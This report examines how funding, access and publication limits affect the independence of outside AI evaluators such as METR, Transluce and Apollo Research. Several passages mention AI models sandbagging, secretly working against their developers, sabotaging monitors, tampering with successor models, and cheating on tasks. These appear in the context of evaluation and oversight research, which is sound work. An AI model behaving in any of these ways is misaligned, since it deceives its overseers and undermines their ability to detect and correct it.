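Transluce, the non-profit that founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, publishes how much of its revenue comes from people who work at AI companies. In 2025, 32% came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees, all as unrestricted donations. The companies themselves gave nothing, and as of November 2026 Transluce had never carried out a paid evaluation.

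If Transluce published a damning report on Anthropic and half of the money from Anthropic's employees stopped, Transluce would lose 16% of its revenue without anyone breaking an agreement. But we can't infer from this dependence what the donors want. People who work at Anthropic and give money to an outside evaluator may well want it to find problems, including problems at Anthropic.

Transluce's policy prevents the most direct kinds of influence. It forbids funding that would give a donor editorial control or put a subject off limits. Anyone who works for a developer, or has a significant financial interest in one, can't evaluate that developer's systems, and the interests of spouses and dependants count too. Transluce itself holds no equity in developers. When it publishes findings about a system, it discloses whether it has received money from the system's developer, that developer's immediate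 competitors or their employees.

The policy still allows Transluce to sell evaluations to developers if both sides disclose the payment. It allows free computing credits on similar terms, and it does not limit the share of revenue that may come from developers or their staff.

Another gap is that the term "developer employee" covers only people who worked for a developer when they gave the money. An engineer who left OpenAI in June with valuable shares could donate in July, and Transluce wouldn't have to count the gift in OpenAI's percentage. The policy also doesn't specify how Transluce would count an employee's gift made through a foundation.

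Readers of a Transluce report can therefore take its funding into account, but they can't calculate how much to discount the findings, and they would learn more by repeating the test.

### The dispute over METR

METR has a stricter rule on donations. It can't accept gifts from employees of frontier AI companies or gifts made at their direction. That rule would have excluded 38% of Transluce's revenue in 2025. METR's supporters include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street and the UK's AI Security Institute. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office.

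METR's rule used to be looser. Barnes, who founded METR, wrote in an older online post (*ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*) that it was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, provided that they made up less than half of its funding and didn't come from senior decision-makers. Barnes gave this and METR's free access to models as reasons why it was "not immune from conflicting incentives".

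METR still accepts that access, including what it calls "significant free tokens". Companies measure and bill the use of their models in tokens, which are pieces of text. An evaluator needs some access to test a model, but METR also uses the tokens for its other research and for engineering, which makes that part closer to a subsidy. If a developer withdrew the free tokens, METR would have to find the money elsewhere or do less research.

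In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to embed evaluators such as METR, citing as a precedent the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, flatly denies that METR is a meaningful check on the company.

Gyges's most serious objection concerns personal relationships. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' staff. Gyges argues that under the rules for financial auditors, METR would probably have to step aside. For example, an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest.

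Gyges also questions METR's financial independence. The essay treats the free tokens as payment in kind, worth many millions of dollars. It also describes an indirect link between METR and Anthropic through Coefficient Giving, a large funder of AI safety work whose main donors are investors in Anthropic. Coefficient's former chief executive now works at Anthropic and is married to its president. Coefficient funded the organisation from which METR separated, as well as a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, that later gave METR $10 million. Gyges suspects that everyone involved expected the money to reach METR, but admits having no proof.

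The remaining objections are about capacity and power. METR has about 35 employees, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands. Unlike a bank dealing with its regulator, Anthropic can also end METR's access at any time.

METR's published statements answer part of Gyges's criticism, though they aren't addressed to Gyges. Its conflict-of-interest policy commits it to reducing conflicts where possible and disclosing the rest in its reports. Staff are supposed to record the details of each conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would trust the assessment materially less. In an older post, *Clarifying METR's auditing role*, METR said it had never intended to claim that it provided "meaningful oversight or accountability", which concedes much of Gyges's argument about power. The comparison with bank supervisors came from Amodei.

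METR's record offers some evidence on whether it softens its findings to keep its access. In May 2026 it publicly criticised Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated research, and in October Anthropic gave it more access than before. METR has therefore kept its access after at least one critical review, though Anthropic might be less tolerant of a finding that delayed an important product.

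Whether METR has enough staff depends on what it is trying to do. Thirty-five people can't supervise everything at Anthropic, but a few specialists can check a particular argument in a risk report. The objection about social ties is harder to answer, because disclosing a friendship doesn't make it easier to write that the friend's work is unsafe. METR could assign people without such ties to each assessment, if it has enough of them.

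Future salaries may be a stronger financial incentive than donations. Bak-Coleman cites METR's disclosure that one evaluator on the October assessment of Anthropic was in talks with the company about a job. He also notes that a former OpenAI employee worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, and that the report's checklist didn't list the earlier job. For comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

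METR can do little to remove this incentive. Barnes said that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies constrains METR's recruitment. Even if a non-profit takes no money from developers, its staff may still be able to earn much more by working for one.

### FrontierMath and the cost of late disclosure

In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had scored just over 25% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems. Earlier models had scored below 2% (Fortune, 2025). The non-profit Epoch AI had built the benchmark from new, unpublished problems.

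OpenAI paid for the FrontierMath benchmark. The first public acknowledgement of this appeared on 20 December, the day OpenAI announced its o3 model. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, points out that four earlier versions of the benchmark's paper hadn't mentioned the company's support.

More than 60 mathematicians had helped create the problems. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, which relies on the LessWrong post for this, they hadn't known about OpenAI's role. Most believed that only Epoch AI would use their work, but OpenAI had access to much of the set, including solutions. Epoch AI kept back some problems for independent tests.

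Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI admitted the organisation had made mistakes and said its contract had prevented earlier disclosure. In *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch AI promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they took part. It also disclosed that OpenAI had commissioned another set of even harder problems.

OpenAI's money clearly influenced the topic, since it paid for a test of advanced mathematics and then for a harder one. It is much less clear whether the money influenced the score. OpenAI ran the o3 test itself, and Besiroglu said the company had agreed orally not to train its models on the problems. Even without training on them, OpenAI could read the questions to learn which kinds of mathematics to train its next model on, an opportunity Google and Anthropic did not have.

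Epoch AI tested the public version of o3 in April 2025 and got a score of about 10%. The earlier result could still be correct, because the public model differed from the one OpenAI had demonstrated, and Epoch AI said OpenAI might have used more computing power or a different selection of problems.

The secrecy did harm whether or not the score was accurate. Mathematicians lost the chance to refuse work that would help OpenAI, and readers of the paper's earlier versions had no reason to ask what access the company had.

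### What pollution inspectors in Gujarat did when the payment changed

Stronger causal evidence comes from outside AI. The Indian state of Gujarat required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a different arrangement in a two-year randomised experiment with 473 factories (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

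About half of the factories kept the usual system. In the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other teams revisited a random sample of the factories soon afterwards and repeated the measurements. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate readings.

Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the soot and dust in their emissions. In the repeat measurements, 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings fell just below the limit.

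Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. The factories responded by cutting their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average. Some auditing firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from hiring more honest people.

The closest parallel in AI is when a developer picks and pays an evaluator, then shows the report to a regulator. The Gujarat results are a good reason to distrust that arrangement, even when the evaluator is a qualified professional. They are less informative about METR or Transluce, which get most of their funding from donors.

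The experiment also changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. Random assignment kept auditors from losing clients by reporting bad news, and repeat measurements made it possible to catch false readings. If a central fund paid AI evaluators but nobody checked their work, the benefit could be much smaller.

Checking is also harder in AI. A second team can put a probe in the same chimney and compare the reading with a legal limit. An AI evaluator makes many more choices, and reasonable choices can produce very different results. METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 depending on how METR counted cheating. A biased evaluator could therefore more easily favour a client without reporting a false number.

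### Has funding changed the result of an AI evaluation?

No study appears to have shown that an evaluator's funding has affected its results. The mapping of system cards describes who funds whom, and the FrontierMath case shows late disclosure and unequal access. Neither compares results from evaluators with different funders on the same test. Such comparisons are hard with existing data because two organisations rarely report results for the same model on the same benchmark.

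Research in medicine gives some reason to expect that funding affects evaluations. A 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, found that studies sponsored by drug and medical device manufacturers reported favourable results about 27% more often than other studies, and favourable conclusions about 34% more often. The conclusions of sponsored studies also agreed with their results less often, which suggests that sponsorship can affect the wording as well as the data. But sponsors weren't assigned at random, and companies may choose to fund trials of their most promising products.

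It is reasonable to assume that paid AI evaluations carry some risk of bias, but nobody knows how large it is. For evaluators funded by donations, even the direction of any bias is uncertain.

### A common fund

One proposed remedy is for developers to pay into a common fund that hires the evaluators. In a July 2025 Tech Policy Press article, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie suggest that each company contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. Leading companies were then spending between $19 billion and $100 billion a year, so each would contribute roughly $10 million to $50 million. Koivula and Tlaie compare this with the fees that large American companies pay their auditors.

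The fund would choose the evaluators as well as pay them, and an independent non-profit would run it with advice from industry and civil society. Evaluators who worked with only one developer would have to move on after a set period and would have a protected way to report interference. Koivula and Tlaie cite the energy company Enron, which paid its auditor millions in consulting fees. The auditor overlooked signs of fraud.

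The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a version with a larger role for government. A federal clearinghouse would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opted in and assign an auditor to each job. The Federation prefers this to testing by a federal agency partly because recent Supreme Court decisions have made such agencies less independent of politics.

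Both plans copy an important feature of the Gujarat experiment by not letting the company under test choose its evaluator. Koivula and Tlaie also want more than one person to check important work, but they don't propose the random repeat tests that may have kept Gujarat's auditors honest. Such tests would be worth adding, even though repeating a full evaluation of a frontier model could be expensive.

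The fund could be too small. If five companies paid an average of $30 million a year, it would have $150 million a year. Anthropic alone expects to invest about $200 million a year in building up evaluation with Accenture. Spending on AI has grown since 2025, so the same percentage would raise more today, but developers could still spend more on evaluators they chose themselves.

Voluntary contributions would also leave the largest payers with some influence. In a fund with five equal contributors, a company that threatened to leave would put a fifth of the budget at risk. A compulsory levy would solve this but would require a law.

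Pooling does less to fix problems with the choice of topic. Koivula and Tlaie want the fund to keep a list of approved methods, which would give whoever writes the list a lot of power. If the list covered cyberattacks but left out the pay of data labellers, every evaluator that relied on the fund would have the same gap. A fund also wouldn't stop an evaluator from hoping for a job at the company being tested, a risk Koivula and Tlaie acknowledge.

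Leicht is more concerned about a different conflict of interest, in which the same donors fund both evaluators and the policy groups that lobby for compulsory evaluations. He suggests that evaluators become ordinary for-profit contractors, with government institutes and civil-society groups as the customers who decide what to test. That way, the developer wouldn't be the client, and the people who argue for more testing wouldn't earn money from it. But the civil-society groups would need someone to fund the testing.

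## Who decides what an outside evaluator may see and publish?

A common fund could pay evaluators without involving the developer, but only the developer can give them access to an unreleased model, its training records or the engineers who built it. The company being evaluated therefore decides what outsiders see beyond what any customer can use, and it usually sets conditions on what they publish.

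### Five levels of access

| What the evaluator can use | What it can help establish | Who usually gets it |
|---|---|---|
| The finished product, through an ordinary account | How the whole product treats a user, including age checks and parental alerts | Anyone, including civil-society groups and journalists |
| The API, the interface for software developers | How a released model answers thousands of prompts | Anyone who can pay, including university researchers |
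| An unreleased model, sometimes without its safeguards | What the model could do in the wrong hands, in time to change it | A few evaluators by agreement, and some government institutes |
| The model's raw reasoning or internal workings | Whether it recognises a test or hides what it can do | Fewer evaluators still, except for open-weight models |
| Internal documents and staff | How the company trains, uses and monitors its models | Embedded evaluators and a few reviewers |

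More access doesn't always help answer a question. Inspecting a model's internal workings may not reveal whether ChatGPT alerts a parent, which anyone with two accounts can test.

For dangerous abilities, though, the public product can mislead. A chatbot that refuses to discuss a virus may know a lot about it. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how outside testers in biology and cybersecurity used models with and without safeguards. Several organisations could also read the raw chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A tester who sees only a wrong answer can't tell whether the model couldn't do the task or was deliberately doing badly, which is called sandbagging, but the chain of thought sometimes reveals sandbagging.

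Some dangers also arise before there is a finished model to test. Apollo Research argues that tests of the final version couldn't have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face, because it arose much earlier in development. While only the company's own staff are using a model, it might also tamper with its successor. Other risks depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every place where its agents work, and evaluators can't learn that by prompting the model.

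Internal documents can change how a reader understands a public claim. In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version, which METR was able to read. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. Anthropic's public statement was accurate, but few readers would have guessed that its estimate was so close to two.

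A company can shape some kinds of inside evidence more easily than others. For its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2025) received existing internal documents and written answers to its questions, and interviewed key employees. A company can prepare its answers with the evaluator in mind, but it's harder to do that with a document that staff wrote months earlier for their own use. An evaluator with access to old files can therefore use them to check what people say in interviews.

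### From approval to redaction

OpenAI has published parts of the contracts it used for testing before release. Under one contract, evaluators could publish their research only after OpenAI approved it in writing. Confidential information included the outputs of any model version that was not yet public, so an evaluator who found a fault in an early version that OpenAI never released would have needed permission to describe it. Another excerpt made the terms of the agreement confidential.

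OpenAI said it reviewed publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular all published reports after such reviews, so the clause didn't prevent publication. But a developer and an evaluator can disagree about the facts, and this contract let the developer make the final decision.

METR tried another procedure with four developers for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company received a private report and approved which non-public information METR could disclose. METR then wrote the public report itself.

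The embedded arrangements of late 2026 give evaluators more freedom. The developer can remove confidential passages, but the evaluator can tell readers that something is missing. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right to explain the conditions and limits of the work "meta-transparency". Readers still can't see the missing evidence, but they know they are relying on the evaluator's judgement.

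### The embedded arrangements of 2026

Anthropic announced on 15 October 2026 that six METR employees had begun working inside the company. OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The table compares the terms.

| Arrangement | Task | What the evaluators can see | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Assessing the risks of Anthropic's models and practices | Internal tools and information, with access like an employee's | Anthropic can require redactions but has no veto |
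| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developer | Selected models, training data, evaluation results and monitoring systems, and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, and special rules cover what staff say |
| METR at OpenAI | Looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |
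| Transluce at OpenAI | Spending six weeks on the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models with their raw reasoning, selected tests and many transcripts | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging training runs | The internal workings of models | Goodfire reports mainly to OpenAI's researchers but will publish some findings |

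(Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error, in which a model gets rewards for good results.)

METR's team at Anthropic uses the company's equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) that Anthropic can't veto the team's conclusions. Anthropic presents the arrangement as a substitute for publishing information that could help criminals or competitors. Outsiders examine the material in private, then tell the public what they concluded and why.

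The OpenAI agreements start from a defined question. METR can set its own priorities and design its own searches, but only within the training run that OpenAI selected. The largest run is a sensible place to start, but METR might never see a problem that occurred in a smaller one.

Apollo will test four claims: that training didn't reward models for subverting their developer's control, that strong tests don't provoke such behaviour, that it hasn't happened during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Under Apollo's terms, which Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI can't request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

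The terms for conversations with staff are stricter. Suppose an engineer tells an Apollo evaluator that a monitor was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently, perhaps from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI against gossip and honest mistakes. But asking for confirmation may alert OpenAI that an employee has talked to Apollo, and an engineer who expects that may keep quiet.

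*Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that Transluce's staff will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally. They can't publish results about it, although some of the most serious risks may arise in such models. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can press OpenAI to fix a problem, but the public may not learn about it.

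Developers have security reasons for some of these limits. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole a key for using public models and spent a substantial amount of METR's credits. In May, other attackers tried and failed to reach internal data through part of its system that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it treated both as near-misses. A developer could reasonably insist that evaluators work on its computers and premises, but security is a much weaker reason for limiting which employees they may talk to there.

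### OpenAI's pledge of employee-like access

On 12 September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access" to the company's internal systems. Critics compared the November agreements with that promise. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, complained that the assessors had very narrow access and that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read Slack, where staff discuss their work.

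Apollo's evaluators can have substantive conversations only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI first. Von Arx argued that ordinary conversations matter because employees "help you find your blind spots". An evaluator can request a document only if she knows or suspects it exists, and she might learn about it from a colleague at lunch.

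OpenAI told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that the company expects to deepen the relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models.

The critics are right about the pledge, because Transluce, which has no obvious reason to play down its own access, writes that this access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Mowshowitz thinks the programme may satisfy the voluntary commitments OpenAI made at the White House in September, which are weaker than what Altman promised. He still welcomes the programme because OpenAI did this much without being forced to, and he considers the four organisations good choices.

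A short pilot may be a sensible start, because neither side has much experience of working like this. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow theirs with a broader assessment in early 2027, but they haven't settled the details. If the later agreements are just as narrow, OpenAI will find it much harder to describe the first ones as a step towards employee-like access.

Anthropic has come closer to giving outside evaluators the employee-like access it promised, but the public hasn't necessarily seen more evidence as a result. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from METR's October assessment and used that right heavily, so METR included a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to protect.

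### AEF-1 and the open letter

According to Adan and colleagues' summary of AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, evaluators need at least open-ended access to query a model, and ideally access to its internal workings. They also need enough computing power to explore unexpected results, enough time to be thorough, and control over the scope, methods and presentation of the findings. METR, SecureBio and Transluce have begun using the standard, and Transluce will use it to document its conditions at OpenAI.

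The embedded arrangements clearly exceed AEF-1's minimum for access but do less well on control over scope, at least at OpenAI. Whether six weeks is enough for Transluce depends on what it finds, since one suspicious result can take weeks to explain.

The forum asked for more in its open letter of 18 September 2026. The table compares the letter's five conditions with the terms that the developers and evaluators have announced.

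| Condition in the letter | METR at Anthropic | The four pilots at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators are independent and control their own reports | Largely met, although METR accepts free use of Anthropic's models | Mixed, because Transluce takes no payment but Goodfire works mainly for OpenAI's researchers |
| Companies embed several evaluators with different expertise | Partly met, since Anthropic also works with SecureBio and Accenture | Partly met, with four organisations that all start with alignment and safeguards |
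| Evaluators can publish, subject only to limited and temporary redactions | Partly met, because METR can disclose redactions but Anthropic's power to make them has been broad | Partly met, because evaluators can explain their limits but Transluce can't publish on internal-only models |
| Evaluators have protection from retaliation | Weak, since Anthropic can end METR's access | Weak, since OpenAI can decline to continue after a pilot |
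| Access equals that of highly privileged employees | Closest to being met | Not met |

The first condition is hard to judge from legal form or payment alone. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire refused. The refusal is some evidence that Goodfire values its independence, but an evaluator that might sell itself to the company it examines has an unusual reason to stay on good terms with that company.

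The letter's third condition allows redactions only to protect critical interests in intellectual property, customers' information, privacy, security and public safety. OpenAI can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and "other non-public information", which could cover almost anything an evaluator learns inside the company. The same condition calls for prompt and unfiltered contact with the board, and OpenAI does better there because Transluce can take a dispute directly to the Safety and Security Committee.

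The fourth condition is probably the hardest to write into a contract. A company can promise not to sue an evaluator over a reasonable but unflattering conclusion, but if it later declines to renew the agreement, it can't easily prove that the conclusion wasn't the reason. The AI Evaluator Forum therefore asks for funding that would continue even after a critical report, which neither company could credibly provide on its own.

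Some of the letter's signatories would benefit if companies followed it, including the heads of several evaluation organisations that would be obvious candidates for the work. Others, such as the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Arvind Narayanan, have less to gain. The letter describes embedded evaluation as an addition to public transparency and broader access for independent researchers.

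### Researchers without an agreement

Most university and civil-society researchers work outside the developer and test its systems through the public product or the API, usually under terms the company wrote. Their tests can look like misuse. A researcher who sends a chatbot 500 requests for help with self-harm, to find out how often it refuses, resembles someone the company wants to block. She may lose the study if the company closes her account halfway through, and she may also worry about a lawsuit if she publishes the prompts that got the chatbot to help.

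These researchers therefore ask for a safe harbour, a promise that they won't face legal action or lose access for testing in good faith. Stanford HAI reported that speakers widely supported the idea at an October 2024 workshop organised by researchers at Stanford, MIT, Princeton and Humane Intelligence. Harley Geiger of the Hacking Policy Council, an industry group, told the workshop that existing law provides for security testing but should also explicitly cover tests for bias, discrimination and toxic output. At the time, someone who showed how to steal a password through a chatbot might have had better legal protection than someone who showed that it insulted Muslims.

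Software security has a longer history than AI of arrangements for outsiders to report flaws. A software company publishes rules for reporting, promises not to take legal action against people who follow them, and sometimes pays a reward. AI researchers have no settled rules. Nicholas Carlini, then at Google DeepMind, said his own procedure was to write a paper and post it online. He also said it isn't clear whom to warn about a flaw in a model that many other companies have built into their products.

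Developers have mostly helped researchers in ways other than a general safe harbour. They offer free API credits for safety research, which make a study cheaper but don't protect the researcher. Some run programmes through HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with people who look for flaws. Its chief legal officer told the workshop that these programmes had reduced participants' legal risks. OpenAI has also recruited outside experts to a red-teaming network. In each case the developer decides who can take part or what they can test, whereas a general safe harbour would also protect researchers whose projects the company hadn't invited.

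It is hard to measure how much research the lack of protection prevents, because studies that researchers were afraid to start leave no record. Geiger said real examples would help persuade lawmakers, which suggests that advocates didn't have many. The Center for Countering Digital Hate and Common Sense Media have repeatedly published critical tests based on invented users, so the risk doesn't stop everyone, though a PhD student without a legal department might be more cautious.

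A safe harbour would also need limits. Without them, anyone a company caught seeking instructions for a weapon could claim to be a researcher. The safe harbour could, for example, require researchers to report a dangerous flaw to the company before publishing it and to leave other people's data alone. Such conditions would exclude much of this misuse.

### Designing a test and controlling the infrastructure

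Even a researcher with full legal protection needs computing power and a model to test. Adan and colleagues studied who controls these resources, using a framework called PAAI (power, access, adequacy and independence). Power includes design authority and infrastructure authority, introduced earlier with Kenya's tests. Access covers the terms on which evaluators get resources, adequacy covers whether the resources are good enough, and independence covers whether evaluators can choose, run, publish and continue their tests without someone else's approval.

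The researchers searched for African evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025. They assessed 47 of more than 200 candidate sources and kept 12 projects. Three people coded each project separately and then resolved their disagreements. Two of the 12 projects ran no models, and in two others African institutions had no role in the design or analysis. The table shows the remaining eight.

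| What African evaluators controlled | Projects | Their independence |
|---|---|---|
| Design and infrastructure | Sunbird AI's speech recognition tests, the SAfriSenti project | High |
| Design and part of the infrastructure | Lelapa AI's tests of its InkubaLM model | Partial |
| Design only | Uhura, AfroBench, IrokoBench | Partial |
| Part of the design | Kenya's tasks in the joint exercise on agents | Minimal |
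| Neither | Kenya's part in a joint exercise on languages | None |

Evaluators who controlled a test's design but not its infrastructure never had more than partial independence. The researchers acknowledge that this is partly due to the definitions, which count the ability to run and repeat a test as part of independence, so an evaluator who can't run a test without help can't score highly. With only eight cases, the finding is better read as a description of these projects than as a general rule.

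The researchers code a philanthropic grant as the evaluator's own resource for as long as it lasts, but free credits from a technology company as partial control at most. This distinction makes sense if the company can withdraw the credits during the project, but an evaluator still has to find more money once a grant ends. The coding also uses "independence" in a particular sense. Lelapa was testing a model it had built itself, so its work was a first-party evaluation, and its independence rating concerns its dependence on Microsoft's computing credits.

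Money and hardware weren't always the main obstacle. SAfriSenti, led from two South African universities, used their equipment and some rented computing, with no outside funding. Its reliance on volunteers to label the data limited its size. A fetal ultrasound study led from Barcelona ran on a single consumer graphics card. Hospitals in five African countries supplied the scans, and ten African clinicians and researchers became co-authors for collecting images, but none of their institutions designed the study or analysed the results.

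None of the 12 projects documented access to an unreleased model or to the internal workings of a proprietary one. They therefore found any problems in commercial models after the companies had decided to release those models. AfroBench covered 64 African languages, far more than most benchmarks, but used credits from two providers. A team that uses such credits may have to apply again to test next year's models.

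The researchers also examined the three joint exercises by government institutes to see whether the pattern was specific to Africa. Whoever led an exercise also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. In the language exercise, Singapore ran the tests for all ten languages on its own platform and wrote the guide for judging answers, while Kenya judged and analysed the answers in Kiswahili. Australia ran its own tests in both later exercises, so an institute could control some of the work without leading.

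The division may have affected the quality of the results. In the exercise on agents, automated scoring was least reliable for Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. No Indian institute belonged to the network, and Kenya didn't control the scoring tools. Nobody can tell from the records whether giving Kenya more control would have prevented the errors, but Kiswahili speakers were well placed to notice them.

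The same distinction applies to well-funded evaluators working inside rich companies. METR can design its own searches at OpenAI, but OpenAI supplies the training run, the records and the computers. Although METR has far more money and expertise than most of the African projects, it can do only as much of this work as OpenAI allows.

### Access without agreed methods

An evaluator can have full access and still not understand what it sees. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) makes this distinction in its title. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, similarly argued about METR's place at Anthropic that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

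Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that the discussion of outside auditors has got ahead of the science. Cotra works at METR but wrote it in a personal capacity. An accountant can check a company's profit because accountants agree on how to define and calculate it. AI companies don't make standard, checkable claims about the risk of losing control of their models, and researchers have no settled way to measure that risk. Even a good score on an alignment benchmark may mean only that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

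METR's assessment of Anthropic supports this argument. METR saw far more than the public did, but reported that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Researchers at both organisations remained quite uncertain how to combine it. Publishing all of it might not have settled the question, but other experts could at least have tried to interpret it themselves.

Outsiders can contribute more when they have something definite to check. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, it trained them to be as dangerous as possible, to estimate what a criminal might achieve by doing the same. Few outside organisations could have repeated such a large experiment, so OpenAI asked outside reviewers to assess its methods and results instead. They didn't need an employee's broad access because they were reviewing a specific experiment. OpenAI changed the final procedure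 in response to their comments, recorded which recommendations it had adopted, and gave reasons for rejecting the others.

Apollo's four claims about OpenAI's models are also fairly specific, which partly answers Cotra's objection. They will be easier to refute than to confirm. One clear case of a model sabotaging its monitor during internal use would disprove the claim that no model has done so. If Apollo finds no such case in four months, the models may be behaving well, or Apollo may have looked in the wrong records.

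## Which evaluations should each kind of organisation do?

In January 2025, Thurnherr and colleagues published a memo through an Oxford University research group on how governments could decide who should write which AI tests. It compares the four arrangements mentioned earlier, each of which has a typical weakness.

A government institute can use classified information and doesn't depend on AI companies, but writing every test itself is expensive and does little to build up other evaluators. Contractors bring specialist skills, but coordinating them takes extra work. Grants let outside organisations experiment and replicate work, but give the government less control over quality. A developer has the expertise and the model, so it can often write a test cheaply, but it benefits if the test is easy to pass.

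### The Oxford criteria

The memo lists eight criteria for choosing among these arrangements, though its abstract mentions nine. Four concern the risk: what specialist knowledge the test needs, whether it needs classified information, how soon the harm could happen, and whether the organisation writing the test has good reason to prevent that harm. The other four concern the method: how much access to the model it needs, what it costs, what technical skills it takes, and how easily others can verify that it works. The worked examples also consider how uncertain the risk is and how far testers have standardised their methods.

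Officials first rule out every organisation that couldn't write the test, for example because it lacks security clearance or can't get access to the model. They then compare the rest on how quickly each would produce a working test and whether each is independent enough, given how serious the harm would be. If a capable organisation has a conflict of interest, Thurnherr and colleagues ask whether a public body would notice if the organisation's test didn't work, and how long that would take.

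This makes the method more flexible than a ban on self-testing. A developer could write a test for its own model as long as outsiders would quickly discover if it was too easy.

Thurnherr and colleagues acknowledge that the answers will differ between countries and depend on the size of each risk, which researchers haven't settled. The co-authors include staff of Apollo Research and SecureBio, both of which could receive the kind of grants the memo recommends.

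### Help with biological weapons and bias in hiring advice

The memo covers two kinds of test for biological weapons risk and gives different answers about who should run them. One checks whether a model can give detailed instructions for an advanced weapon, using methods that need extensive access to the model. Thurnherr and colleagues assign this test to government institutes because the people who write it may need classified information and governments already employ experts on such weapons.

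The other is an uplift study of whether a model helps people by explaining information that is already public. The people who write it need to know biology but probably don't need clearance. Few people can write such tests, and it is hard to predict all the ways a model could help. Thurnherr and colleagues therefore recommend paying several outside organisations to write them, and perhaps also requiring AI companies to write some that others can verify.

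The memo's questions also apply to hiring, though it gives no hiring example. Suppose a researcher gives a chatbot 2,000 pairs of CVs in random order and asks which candidate in each pair to interview. The two CVs in a pair are identical except that one has a man's name and the other a woman's. If the chatbot picks the man in 53% of the pairs, the result is unlikely to be chance, because the margin of error is about 2 percentage points. With only 200 pairs, the margin would be about 7 points, and the same result would show very little.

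| Question | Detailed instructions for a biological weapon | Bias in a chatbot's hiring advice |
|---|---|---|
| What must the authors know? | Advanced biology and weapons | Hiring, discrimination and basic statistics |
| Do they need classified information? | Possibly | No |
| What access do they need? | Extensive access to the model | An ordinary account or the API |
| What could a bad test lead to? | An attack that kills many people | Unfair treatment of many applicants |
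| Who could check the test? | A few people with clearance | Anyone who has the CVs |
| Who should write it? | A government institute | University researchers or civil-society groups with grants, and developers too |

Very few organisations could write the weapons test, because it involves secret and dangerous information. Almost anyone could write the hiring test, including the developer, because outsiders would soon notice if it left out an obvious comparison.

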